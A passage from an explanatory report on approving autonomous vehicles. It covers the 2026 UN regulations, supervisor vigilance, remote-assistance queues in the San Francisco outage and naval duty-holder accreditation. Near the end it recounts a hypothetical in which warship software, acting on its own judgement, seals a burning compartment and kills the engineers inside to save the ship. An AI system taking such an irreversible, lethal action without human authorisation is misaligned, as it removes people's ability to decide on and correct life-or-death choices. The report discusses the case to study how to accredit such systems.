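The case for using numbers anyway is that an official who approves an autonomous taxi acts on some degree of confidence, whether or not anyone states it. "High confidence" might mean 80% to one reviewer and 99% to another, and they may never notice the difference. A reasonable compromise is to calculate probabilities where there are data, ask each reviewer for a personal estimate of the probability that the safety case as a whole is correct, and check whether the decision would change if that estimate were wrong.

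### The new UN rules

The new UN rules make a safety case a condition of approval for driverless road vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for two texts with the same technical requirements. One is a regulation under a 1958 treaty, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

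The first of these is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft and put the number 185 in brackets. It will become law around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of the notice. The treaty has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would block it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, which the notice contradicts.

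GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records 12 votes in favour of the global technical regulation, counting the European Union once, and three abstentions. The regulation has existed since that vote but has no direct legal effect. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and must give the reason in writing if it finds that it can't adopt it.

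Under both texts, auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which consists of its procedures for finding hazards, testing software, deciding who may release it and learning from incidents. An audit can show that a company holds hazard reviews, but not that the reviewers considered a particular hazard, such as rain. Haddon-Cave had criticised audits that examined only the process.

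The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulation can cover the most situations, a track lets testers try dangerous ones with the real vehicle, and real roads may produce situations that nobody thought to simulate. The results go into the safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as subject to review by the relevant authority.

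The authority can run its own tests to check the claims in the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposed guidance under which the assessor may run these tests in simulation and may choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. The assessor may consider the claims when choosing scenarios, but an assessor who relies only on them will probably miss whatever the developer missed. A proposal from SAE would require the manufacturer to investigate any collision during testing and, if the vehicle had helped to cause it, to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

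Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but the draft does not state an acceptable failure rate. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, as long as they explain their choice, and would not presume any approach to be better than another. The European Commission proposed removing a reference to statistical methods from the guidance on testing how a vehicle responds when it can no longer drive normally. Manufacturers would instead justify the number of tests they ran. The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, when the working group was due to receive a revised version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical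 Regulation* (2026).

This flexibility gives individual authorities a lot of influence. CTV News reports that the 1958 treaty lets manufacturers sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approvals. The British representative replied that it would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. One lenient authority could therefore allow a dangerous vehicle onto the roads of many countries.

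After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Each vehicle must also record safety-related data, which investigators can use to check the manufacturer's account of a crash.

### American cars and European aircraft

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. NHTSA looks for problems afterwards. This system works for brakes, but Sidley notes that no federal regulation covers automated driving yet. A manufacturer can therefore certify a driverless car without submitting a safety case to NHTSA.

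*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that NHTSA's plans to adapt two existing standards to automated vehicles were still proposals on 3 July 2026. Sidley thinks that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, but that the text may influence what American regulators consider credible evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

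European aviation is taking a different approach by writing rules for the learned component itself. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a draft proposal, which had no legal force, and invited comments until February 2026. It would require "learning assurance", which means documenting where the training data came from, how well they cover the operating domain, how the developer trained the network, and how it performs on data it has not seen. An inspector could then trace a network back to its training data, but still could not trace each thing it does to a written rule. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, so it would not provide a way to certify an aircraft that flies itself.

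### The possible decisions

An official who has read the review can do more than accept or reject the application. For the taxi in the example, the choices are roughly these:

- Refuse, if the design has a serious flaw that testing can't resolve, such as a radar that shares the cameras' power supply and fails with them.
- Ask for more evidence, if the developer can get it without exposing the public, as with the radar tests in the rain.
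- Approve a limited pilot, if the remaining doubt is about how the taxi copes with real streets and a small fleet would show this fairly quickly.
- Approve with restrictions, if the doubt concerns conditions that the taxi can avoid.
- Approve in full, if the evidence covers the whole operating domain and the remaining doubts would not change the decision.

A restriction helps only if the taxi can follow it. A ban on driving in heavy rain removes the doubt about the radar if the taxi can tell when the rain has become heavy and then stop somewhere safe. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require evidence that a system recognises the edge of its operating domain and can enter and leave the domain safely.

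Britain's pilot scheme shows how much evidence even a limited approval can require. It allows vehicles on public roads without a human driver for the first time. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the operator needs approval for the vehicle, a permit if it carries paying passengers, and a special order exempting it from rules it can't meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended with the engine running. The operator must also show that the automated driving is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. A pilot like this tests a safety case that the authority already finds credible, and does not replace that case.

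### A worked decision

Suppose a reviewer of another taxi fleet is 80% sure that it will cause 0.5 harms per million miles. The other 20% is the chance of a hidden flaw, in which case the fleet will cause 4. Human drivers on the same streets cause 2. The fleet's expected rate is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 harms per million miles

Full approval would therefore lower expected harm by 40%, but it carries a 20% chance of doubling the harm. The expected rate of harm stays below the human rate as long as the chance of a flaw is below 43%, so a reviewer who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 40% would both approve on this measure alone.

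A pilot of one million miles can reduce the doubt. A good fleet would complete it without harm 61% of the time (e^(−0.5)), but a flawed one only 1.8% of the time (e^(−4)). After a pilot without harm, the chance that the fleet is flawed is

(0.2 × 0.018) / (0.2 × 0.018 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 0.7%

The pilot has only about an even chance of ending without harm, so the official should decide in advance what to do if harm occurs.

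| Harms in the pilot | Chance of this result | Chance that the fleet is flawed | Expected harms per million miles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 26% | 6% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 9% | 33% | 1.6 |
| 3 or more | 16% | 93% | 3.8 |

The programme should not end after one harm, because the fleet is still very likely to be good. After two, full approval would still lower expected harm, but the chance of a flaw would be one in three, so extending the pilot might be wiser.

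The pilot is so informative because these harms are common. If all three rates were a hundred times lower, as they might be for deaths, a million miles without harm would reduce the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 19%. The result also depends on the pilot resembling the full service. If a specialist rode in each taxi, as in Madrid, and prevented three out of four harms, a pilot without harm would leave a 9% chance that the fleet is flawed. Even without a specialist, if the flaw caused 2.5 harms per million miles instead of 4, a pilot without harm would leave a chance of about 3%.

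### What waiting costs

A pilot delays the benefit if the fleet is good. Suppose a full fleet would replace 100 million miles of human driving in a year, and the pilot lasts one month, during which people drive the remaining miles. The official approves the full fleet if the pilot causes no more than two harms. The table shows the expected harms over the year, with and without the power to withdraw approval after a month of full service.

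| Decision | If the fleet is good | If it is flawed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Approve in full at once | 50 | 400 | 120 |
| Pilot, then decide | 63 | 246 | 100 |
| Approve in full at once, withdraw if flawed | 50 | 217 | 83 |
| Pilot, then decide, withdraw if flawed | 63 | 206 | 92 |

If the official can't withdraw approval, the pilot causes less expected harm than full approval as long as it takes no more than about three months. Finishing in one month would take about 240 taxis, if each drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 20 taxis, like Madrid's, would need a year, which is too long in this example.

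If withdrawal is quick and reliable, full approval is slightly better on average than a pilot, because a large fleet reveals a flaw within weeks. But a flaw also does more damage before the fleet is withdrawn. A flawed fleet harms about 17 more people than human drivers would have if the official approves it at once, compared with about six more if there is a pilot first.

### Early deployment and consent

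The argument for early deployment is that, in the example, each month without the fleet adds nearly seven expected harms. The people harmed by that delay are as real as those harmed by a flawed taxi, but nobody will ever know which crashes the taxis would have prevented. An official who counts only the harms caused by approval will therefore wait too long.

However, pedestrians did not agree to take part. This was also an objection to risk transfer, but it is stronger here because the 20% chance of a flaw makes deployment partly an experiment, and researchers normally need consent from the people they experiment on.

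Taken literally, a rule that people must consent to the risks imposed on them would forbid almost all driving. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the street with learner drivers, and no official could ask everyone in a city. Refusing to approve an autonomous vehicle also exposes people to a risk they did not choose, because human drivers will continue to hit them. Some philosophers would reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That distinction matters somewhat for the developer, but less for a regulator whose job is to decide which drivers may use the road.

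A better test is whether the bystanders themselves can expect to be safer. If they can, it is reasonable to suppose that most would agree if someone could ask them. The overall figures don't settle this. Suppose that of the 2 harms per million miles from human drivers, 1.5 fall on people in cars and 0.5 on pedestrians, while the fleet's harms fall equally on both groups. The expected rate for pedestrians is then

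0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 harms per million miles

This is 20% more than pedestrians face now, although total harm falls by 40%. Pedestrians would have good reason to object to full approval, which would mean ten more expected harms to them over 100 million miles. The pilot would mean only 0.1 more, and if it ended without harm, the expected rate for pedestrians would fall to 0.26, about half the human rate. The objection therefore supports a small pilot much more than it supports refusal.

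Emergency medicine has dealt with a similar problem. American rules allow some trials on patients who can't consent, such as people in cardiac arrest, but only if the treatment might benefit those patients. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand, and an independent committee must monitor the results. A city could set similar conditions for a trial of autonomous taxis. Britain's scheme already includes a local decision, because a passenger service in London needs Transport for London's consent. Mondaq reports that the agency's commissioner recently indicated that no autonomous vehicle operating in Britain meets London's requirements.

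Local consent is worth little if the people giving it can't check the reviewers' 80% confidence in the developer's safety case. A reviewer who missed a hazard would be too confident, and the benefit of full approval disappears once the chance of a flaw reaches 43%. Publishing the safety case, including its stated doubts, would at least let outsiders look for hazards the reviewers missed.

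## Checking whether human supervisors can supply the missing safety

An official who doubts a safety case can still approve the system on condition that somebody watches it, as in Madrid. The approval then relies on a claim about what that person will do, and a reviewer should test that claim as rigorously as the claims about cameras and brakes.

### How an approval takes credit for a person

Car engineers formally account for drivers' ability to prevent harm when they apply ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. They rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and its controllability, which is the share of drivers who could avoid the harm. If a steering fault could kill someone in everyday driving and fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the crash, the steering has to meet the strictest of four sets of requirements.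 If at least 99% could prevent it, the requirements drop by two levels, and the target for random hardware faults loosens tenfold, from one in 100 million hours to one in 10 million, because the manufacturer is relying on the driver to make up the difference.

The evidence for such a rating can be weak. The standard suggests testing about 20 drivers in each scenario and treats success by all 20 as support for the middle rating, which means that 90% to 99% of drivers can control the fault. But if only 86% could, all 20 would still succeed about 5% of the time.

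This may be good enough for a driver who is already steering and feels the car pull to one side. But the supervisor of an autonomous car first has to notice that something is wrong, often without warning, and approval usually requires much more than a factor of ten.

### How often a supervisor may fail

Suppose an autonomous car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and the regulator will accept one uncorrected error every 100 million miles. The supervisor must then make the car 10,000 times safer, which means missing no more than one error in 10,000. The table shows what happens if the supervisor misses more, and how reliable the car would then have to be to meet the regulator's limit.

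| Share of errors the supervisor misses | Uncorrected errors with this car | Error rate the car would need to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | one in 100 million miles | one in 10,000 miles |
| 4 in 10,000 | one in 25 million miles | one in 40,000 miles |
| 1% | one in a million miles | one in a million miles |
| 10% | one in 100,000 miles | one in 10 million miles |
| 28% | one in 36,000 miles | one in 28 million miles |

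HEART, a method British engineers developed in the 1980s to estimate human error, gives an error rate of four in 10,000 for a routine, well-designed task that a person has practised many times and has time to correct. That rate doesn't apply to watching for a rare fault at 70 mph. A closer comparison is in a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the American nuclear regulator in 1983. It estimates that a control room team will fail to diagnose an emergency within ten minutes one time in ten, and within an hour one time in 10,000. These are expert estimates with wide margins of error, but a car's supervisor has only seconds to respond and usually no colleagues to help.

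The 28% comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), an experiment in which Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then swerved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one drivers hit the object, even though they were looking at it, had their hands on the wheel, and had been told that the system might not cope.

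One surprise on a test track doesn't measure how often a professional who has supervised such cars for months would miss a fault. An experiment of this size is also too small to show a miss rate as low as one in 10,000. Even if all 76 drivers had braked in time, the result would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 4% of drivers would miss such an obstacle. By the same formula as for miles without a death, showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 staged faults without a miss. People who face that many faults will also be far more alert than a supervisor who sees one every few weeks.

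The car and the supervisor can also fail together, as the cameras and the radar can in heavy rain. If half of the car's errors happen in fog or low sun, and the supervisor misses a fifth of those because he can't see well either, he misses at least 10% of all the car's errors, however alert he is on clear days.

### Losing attention over time

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the vigilance decrement, the gradual decline in people's ability to notice rare but critical events. Norman Mackworth first measured it in the 1940s, after noticing that radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They caught roughly 85% of the double steps in the first half hour and less than 75% after that.

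*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that Mackworth's volunteers declined less, or not at all, when they had a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. An approval that merely instructs the supervisor to stay alert at all times therefore has little evidence to support it.

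Supervisors can start to miss more faults for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a falling detection rate can mean that people have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or that they now want stronger evidence before they respond. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop attending to the display for a while. Telling supervisors to brake at the first doubt could help if they have become too reluctant to respond, but it won't help if they aren't attending to the display.

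Supervisors also naturally become reluctant to intervene when faults are rare. If a supervisor brakes on mild suspicion once every 500 miles, and real errors occur once every 10,000, about 20 out of 21 interventions will be unnecessary. Each one annoys the passengers and may cause a rear-end collision, so the supervisor learns to wait a little longer before braking.

After more than 75 years, researchers still disagree about what causes the decline in vigilance. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) lists theories based on exhausted mental resources, weakening self-control, mind wandering, and an ongoing judgement about whether one's attention would be better used elsewhere. Recent experiments in the collection found that people who were more motivated and interested declined less. This is encouraging for companies that can make the job interesting, but the decline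 itself is among the most robust results in the field.

These findings may apply less well to cars, because many of the laboratory signals are faint and brief, whereas a car heading for a pedestrian is easy to see. But the classic experiments presented around 30 signals an hour. At an average of 30 mph, a car that errs once in 10,000 miles gives its supervisor one signal in 333 hours, or about one every eight working weeks, which is 10,000 times less often. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the proportion of displays with a target from 2% to 36%, and people caught a smaller share of the targets when they were rare. Even at 2%, a target appeared every couple of minutes.

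### Trusting a machine that is usually right

A supervisor can also stay awake and busy but stop checking the machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people worked at a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic monitor checked the engine instruments, and they were supposed to step in when the monitor missed a malfunction. They caught about 82% of the monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing, and about 33% when it stayed constant.

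In another part of the study, people had nothing to do except watch the instruments, and they caught nearly all the failures. Over-reliance seems to depend largely on where people put their attention when they have other things to do. This suggests that supervisors should have no second task, such as filling in a log or talking to passengers. The result still doesn't justify the one-in-10,000 figure, because these people watched for short periods and saw failures often.

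Someone who has ridden in the car for 300 hours without an error has good reason to trust it for the next hour, which will probably go well too. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, most of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Looking at the road was not enough, because they also had to decide within a few seconds that a car which had never made an error was now making one.

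### Taking back the wheel

Some cars, like those approved in China, warn the driver when the driver needs to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. At 70 mph a car travels 85 metres in that time. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at another task, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

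Approval should depend on how long slow drivers take to respond rather than on the average, because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. People respond faster in an emergency, but if a car gives ten seconds' warning and even 1% of drivers need longer, takeovers will fail 100 times as often as the target above allows.

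A driver can also have hands on the wheel without being in control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a period of automated driving. A car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre in that time.

All these experiments measure how drivers respond to a takeover request. If the network overlooks a pedestrian, the car issues no request, so a reviewer who uses takeover times to justify credit for the driver also needs to know what share of dangerous errors the car detects. If it detects 60%, a driver who relies on the warnings leaves 40% uncorrected, even with a perfect response to every warning.

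### Why a better machine is harder to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, which tends to be the hardest part. They also ask the operator to check the machine, although they installed it because it does the job better. The operator's skill fades from lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, where operators rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training them.

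The following invented figures illustrate the consequences for safety. Their miss rates rise, as the experiments suggest they would.

| The car errs once in | The supervisor misses | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1% | one in 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 5% | one in 20,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 30% | one in 33,000 miles |

The car now errs 100 times less often, but uncorrected errors are only about three times less frequent. If the supervisor's miss rate had risen from 1% to 15% at the first improvement, the car and supervisor together would have become more dangerous, with an uncorrected error every 6,700 miles. So a developer whose supervised fleet has a good record can't assume the record will hold after a software update that makes the car err less often.

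Aviation is the best counterexample. Pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, and airline flying is extremely safe. But an airline crew at cruising altitude usually has minutes to sort out a problem. The two pilots check each other, and they regularly return to a simulator to practise failures they may never see in service. A single supervisor in a city taxi does not have that time, a second person or that training by default. Having someone in the driver's seat did not prevent a test car from killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

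Supervision is still useful while a new fleet collects its first miles, because a supervisor who catches 70% of the errors prevents a lot of harm. But the experiments don't support approving a system that relies on the supervisor for most of the required safety.

### Remote assistants as a queue

Remote assistants answer questions rather than watch for rare faults, so the difficulty is having enough of them free when the questions come. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Any free assistant with the right training can answer a request, and the car decides whether to use the answer.

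Waymo did not say how often its cars send requests. Markey's office asked seven companies the same question, and all of them refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The workload therefore has to be assumed. If each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute, an assistant with 43 cars is busy 43 minutes an hour, or 72% of the time.

Whether that is too much depends on how the company organises the work. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, queueing theory gives these waits for the same 70 people and the same number of requests:

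| Organisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of 70 assistants | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| Seven specialised groups of 10 | 25% | 21 seconds |
| Each assistant alone with 43 cars | 72% | 3.5 minutes |

The ratio of 43 cars per assistant is less alarming than it sounds, because in a large pool an assistant is nearly always free. Waymo falls between the first two rows of the table, because its assistants need a separate certificate for each kind of request. The real load may also be well below 72%, because not all the cars are on the road at once and, by Waymo's account, the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies.

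Much of the public argument has been about distance, since roughly half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. A message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an assistant abroad, compared with 150 for one in the United States. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in that extra tenth of a second. But a full answer takes "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds the car travels 67 metres. No assistant in either country could prevent a collision on that timescale, and Waymo does not claim that they do. Distance matters more for Tesla, which lets its assistants drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

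The pool works only while requests are independent. In the example, seventy assistants normally get about 3,000 one-minute requests an hour and can handle 4,200. If requests rise by more than 40%, the queue starts to grow.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog.

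Waymo (2026) stated in a later filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals were out from noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. Around 5 p.m., requests for assistance rose well above normal and responses slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an assistant responded. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, though several accounts misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says not all of the stops were related to dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car up. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, a little over 60, people had to retrieve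 it.

An example with invented request rates shows how quickly a pool can fail. Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars are in the blackout and each sends four extra requests an hour. The total rises from 3,000 requests an hour to 6,200, but the 70 assistants can answer only 4,200. The queue stops growing at about 560 cars, each waiting about eight minutes, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Cars outside the blackout wait too, since they share the same assistants. To bring demand back within the assistants' capacity, the company would have to take about 400 of the 800 cars off the road.

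The cars had stopped to avoid a crash, but the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least three Waymos that got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and firefighters were blocked on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds from July 2026. None of this would appear in a comparison of crash rates, because nothing hit a Waymo.

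Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was more a failure of operational management than of software. That seems right, because Waymo's software did what its designers intended, and an adequate plan for many simultaneous requests would have avoided most of the trouble. Missy Cummings of George Mason University went further, saying in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives would not give the ratio of assistants to cars or say when capacity would increase.

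Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and it can now mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. It described the confirmation requests as an early precaution that it was adapting to a larger fleet. Sending fewer requests shortens the queue, but it also removes a human check when cars cross dark junctions. If the safety case relied on that check, Waymo needs new evidence that the cars can cross safely without it.

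### When the assistant is wrong

A remote assistant can also answer promptly but wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency has not yet determined the cause.

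The companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible for some advice, such as a suggested path that a cyclist then rides into, because the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. But the car in Austin had requested help with something its software was uncertain about, so it had no independent way to check the reply. Assistants help most when the software is least certain, which is also when the car is least able to catch their mistakes.

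Even good assistants will give some wrong answers in a large fleet. With 3,000 requests an hour and an error rate of four in 10,000, they would give about 29 a day. Most would be harmless, such as sending a car the long way round a parked van. A reviewer should ask which questions could be dangerous to get wrong, and whether the car should put those to two people or wait, which takes about a minute at a school bus.

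### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Attention monitoring is the usual answer to a distracted supervisor. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car gives a warning if the driver looks away from the road. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, such reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28% still crashed. Monitoring is useful for catching a supervisor who is asleep or on the phone, but it can't detect one who is watching the road and trusts the car. Lupiáñez and colleagues report that patterns in response times can predict a lapse of attention. That may eventually help more, although a person who only watches makes few responses to measure.

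The laboratory evidence for breaks is better. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate recount, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. Companies schedule breaks much less often. May Mobility, which runs autonomous shuttles, gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's typically do seven and a half hours of active work with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Aurora's, who support driverless lorries, work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Remote assistants do varied work, so the half-hour limit from the experiments may not apply to them. It does apply to a supervisor in a car, who would probably need a second person to swap with, which is expensive.

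Drills address the rarity of faults. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons that software inserts into X-ray images, which keeps them in practice and shows how many they miss. A company could do the same with remote assistants by mixing recorded situations with known answers into the live requests. If each of 70 assistants answered one test request an hour, the company would have 30,000 results in 18 days, enough to support a claimed error rate of one in 10,000 if nobody made a mistake. The assistants must not be able to recognise the tests, and the recordings must include hard cases like the bus in Austin. Waymo says it trains assistants on recorded events and recertifies them every six months, but it has published no error rate. For supervisors in cars, drills have to happen mostly in a simulator, since nobody can safely stage thousands of faults in traffic.

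A staged handover gives the driver time to take over. The car first prompts the driver to pay attention, then to hold the wheel, and gives up control only once the driver is steering. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the takeover request before it begins an automatic stop, except in an emergency. Ten seconds was more than enough for the average driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study but too short for the slowest, so the automatic stop matters as much as the warning. A staged handover doesn't help with errors the car doesn't detect.

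Research on remote assistance is mostly about making each operator more productive. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of how people guide automated vehicles past road works, found that one operator could handle several requests at once "within certain limits", and that operators were more satisfied with two than with one. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that ranks which cars are likely to need an operator. In San Francisco, such a ranking could have moved a car that was in front of a fire engine to the head of the queue, but operators would not have answered more requests per hour. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it reduces the number of available taxis when its assistants are overloaded. Only this measure limits demand, and it has to take effect within minutes, which Waymo's suspension of service did not.

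The strongest remedy is a vehicle that needs no timely help. Aurora told Markey that its lorries must remain safe even if no assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway, and several other companies made similar claims. Engineers can test this without estimating how attentive assistants are, and the approval then doesn't have to rely on how quickly they respond. But stopping is safe only in the right place. The Waymo that stopped on US 101 caused a crash within minutes, and stopped cars in San Francisco delayed an ambulance. A regulator could therefore make the developer disconnect its assistants for an hour while a large part of the fleet drives on a closed site with unlit traffic lights and emergency vehicles, and record where every car stops.

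## Deciding who accepts the remaining risk and who answers for harm

Even a self-driving taxi that can stop safely without human help will sometimes injure someone. An official has to accept that risk before the taxi carries passengers, and after an injury a court may hold someone responsible. That person is often not the official who accepted the risk months earlier but someone else, such as the supervisor who was in the car when it crashed.

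### Duty holders in the Royal Navy

British defence is unusually explicit about who accepts a risk. Since the Nimrod inquiry it has had duty holders, named people who are responsible for particular risks to life. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, explain how the system works in the Royal Navy.

Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", and the Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities prepare the crew to "operate safely", and the commanding officer makes sure they follow their training and the law. Spayne and colleagues compare the two to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence.

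Military operations sometimes require a ship to depart from civilian safety rules. The commanding officer can accept the resulting risk if it is minor, but more senior duty holders must decide whether to accept a major one. Their rank determines how severe a risk to life they may accept. If there is no time to ask them, the commanding officer may deliberately break a rule, however great the danger to life, but must justify it afterwards.

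It makes sense to send grave risks to senior officers, who can weigh them against the military benefit and postpone an operation. But they are further from the evidence, and a project team may prefer not to involve them. If the team divides a crewless boat into five parts and presents each as just below the commanding officer's limit, the whole boat could carry almost five times the permitted risk without any senior officer having seen it. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole system.

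### Why autonomy merges the two statements

In *Operating itself safely*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025) use a handgun to show where the system fails. Design and maintenance certificates show that the gun is safe to operate, and the soldier's training shows that the soldier can judge when to pull the trigger. If software in the gun decides when to fire, neither the certificates nor the training covers that decision.

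Their 2024 paper has a more disturbing example. A fire breaks out in a warship's machinery space, near a leaking fuel valve. The ship's software estimates that the engineers inside can neither put the fire out nor escape before it reaches the fuel. It seals the compartment and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, killing the engineers and saving the ship. The valves and the gas system worked as certified, and no crew member did anything wrong. A human chief engineer might have made the same decision, but neither authority has assessed the software's judgement.

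Spayne and colleagues think neither authority could do so with its present methods. Training authorities know how to teach people, but checking the data behind a neural network takes data scientists. Equipment authorities rate conventional software by its integrity level, which doesn't work for decisions that nobody can predict. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third statement, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". The first two statements would remain, since the ship still has ordinary valves and the people who maintain it still need training.

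To earn the third statement, a system would go through checks on its computations, its training data, the other systems it meets and its effects on the world. Before development gets far, the navy would ask whether the task needs autonomy at all. A system that passed would receive interim accreditation for a specific environment. It would receive full accreditation after a long period of consistently safe use, and the navy could withdraw that accreditation at any time.

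This resembles the limited pilots described earlier and has the same weakness. By the same formula, showing that a minehunting vessel makes fewer than one dangerous decision in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe decisions in a row. At ten decisions a day, that would take more than eight years, during which the software will probably change. Spayne and colleagues also suggest keeping autonomy mainly for emergencies, such as when an operator is incapacitated. This limits exposure, but a function that runs only in emergencies builds almost no operating record. The lowest layer of checks is also ambitious, because it covers every computation "where reasonably practicable" in systems that typically contain billions of them.

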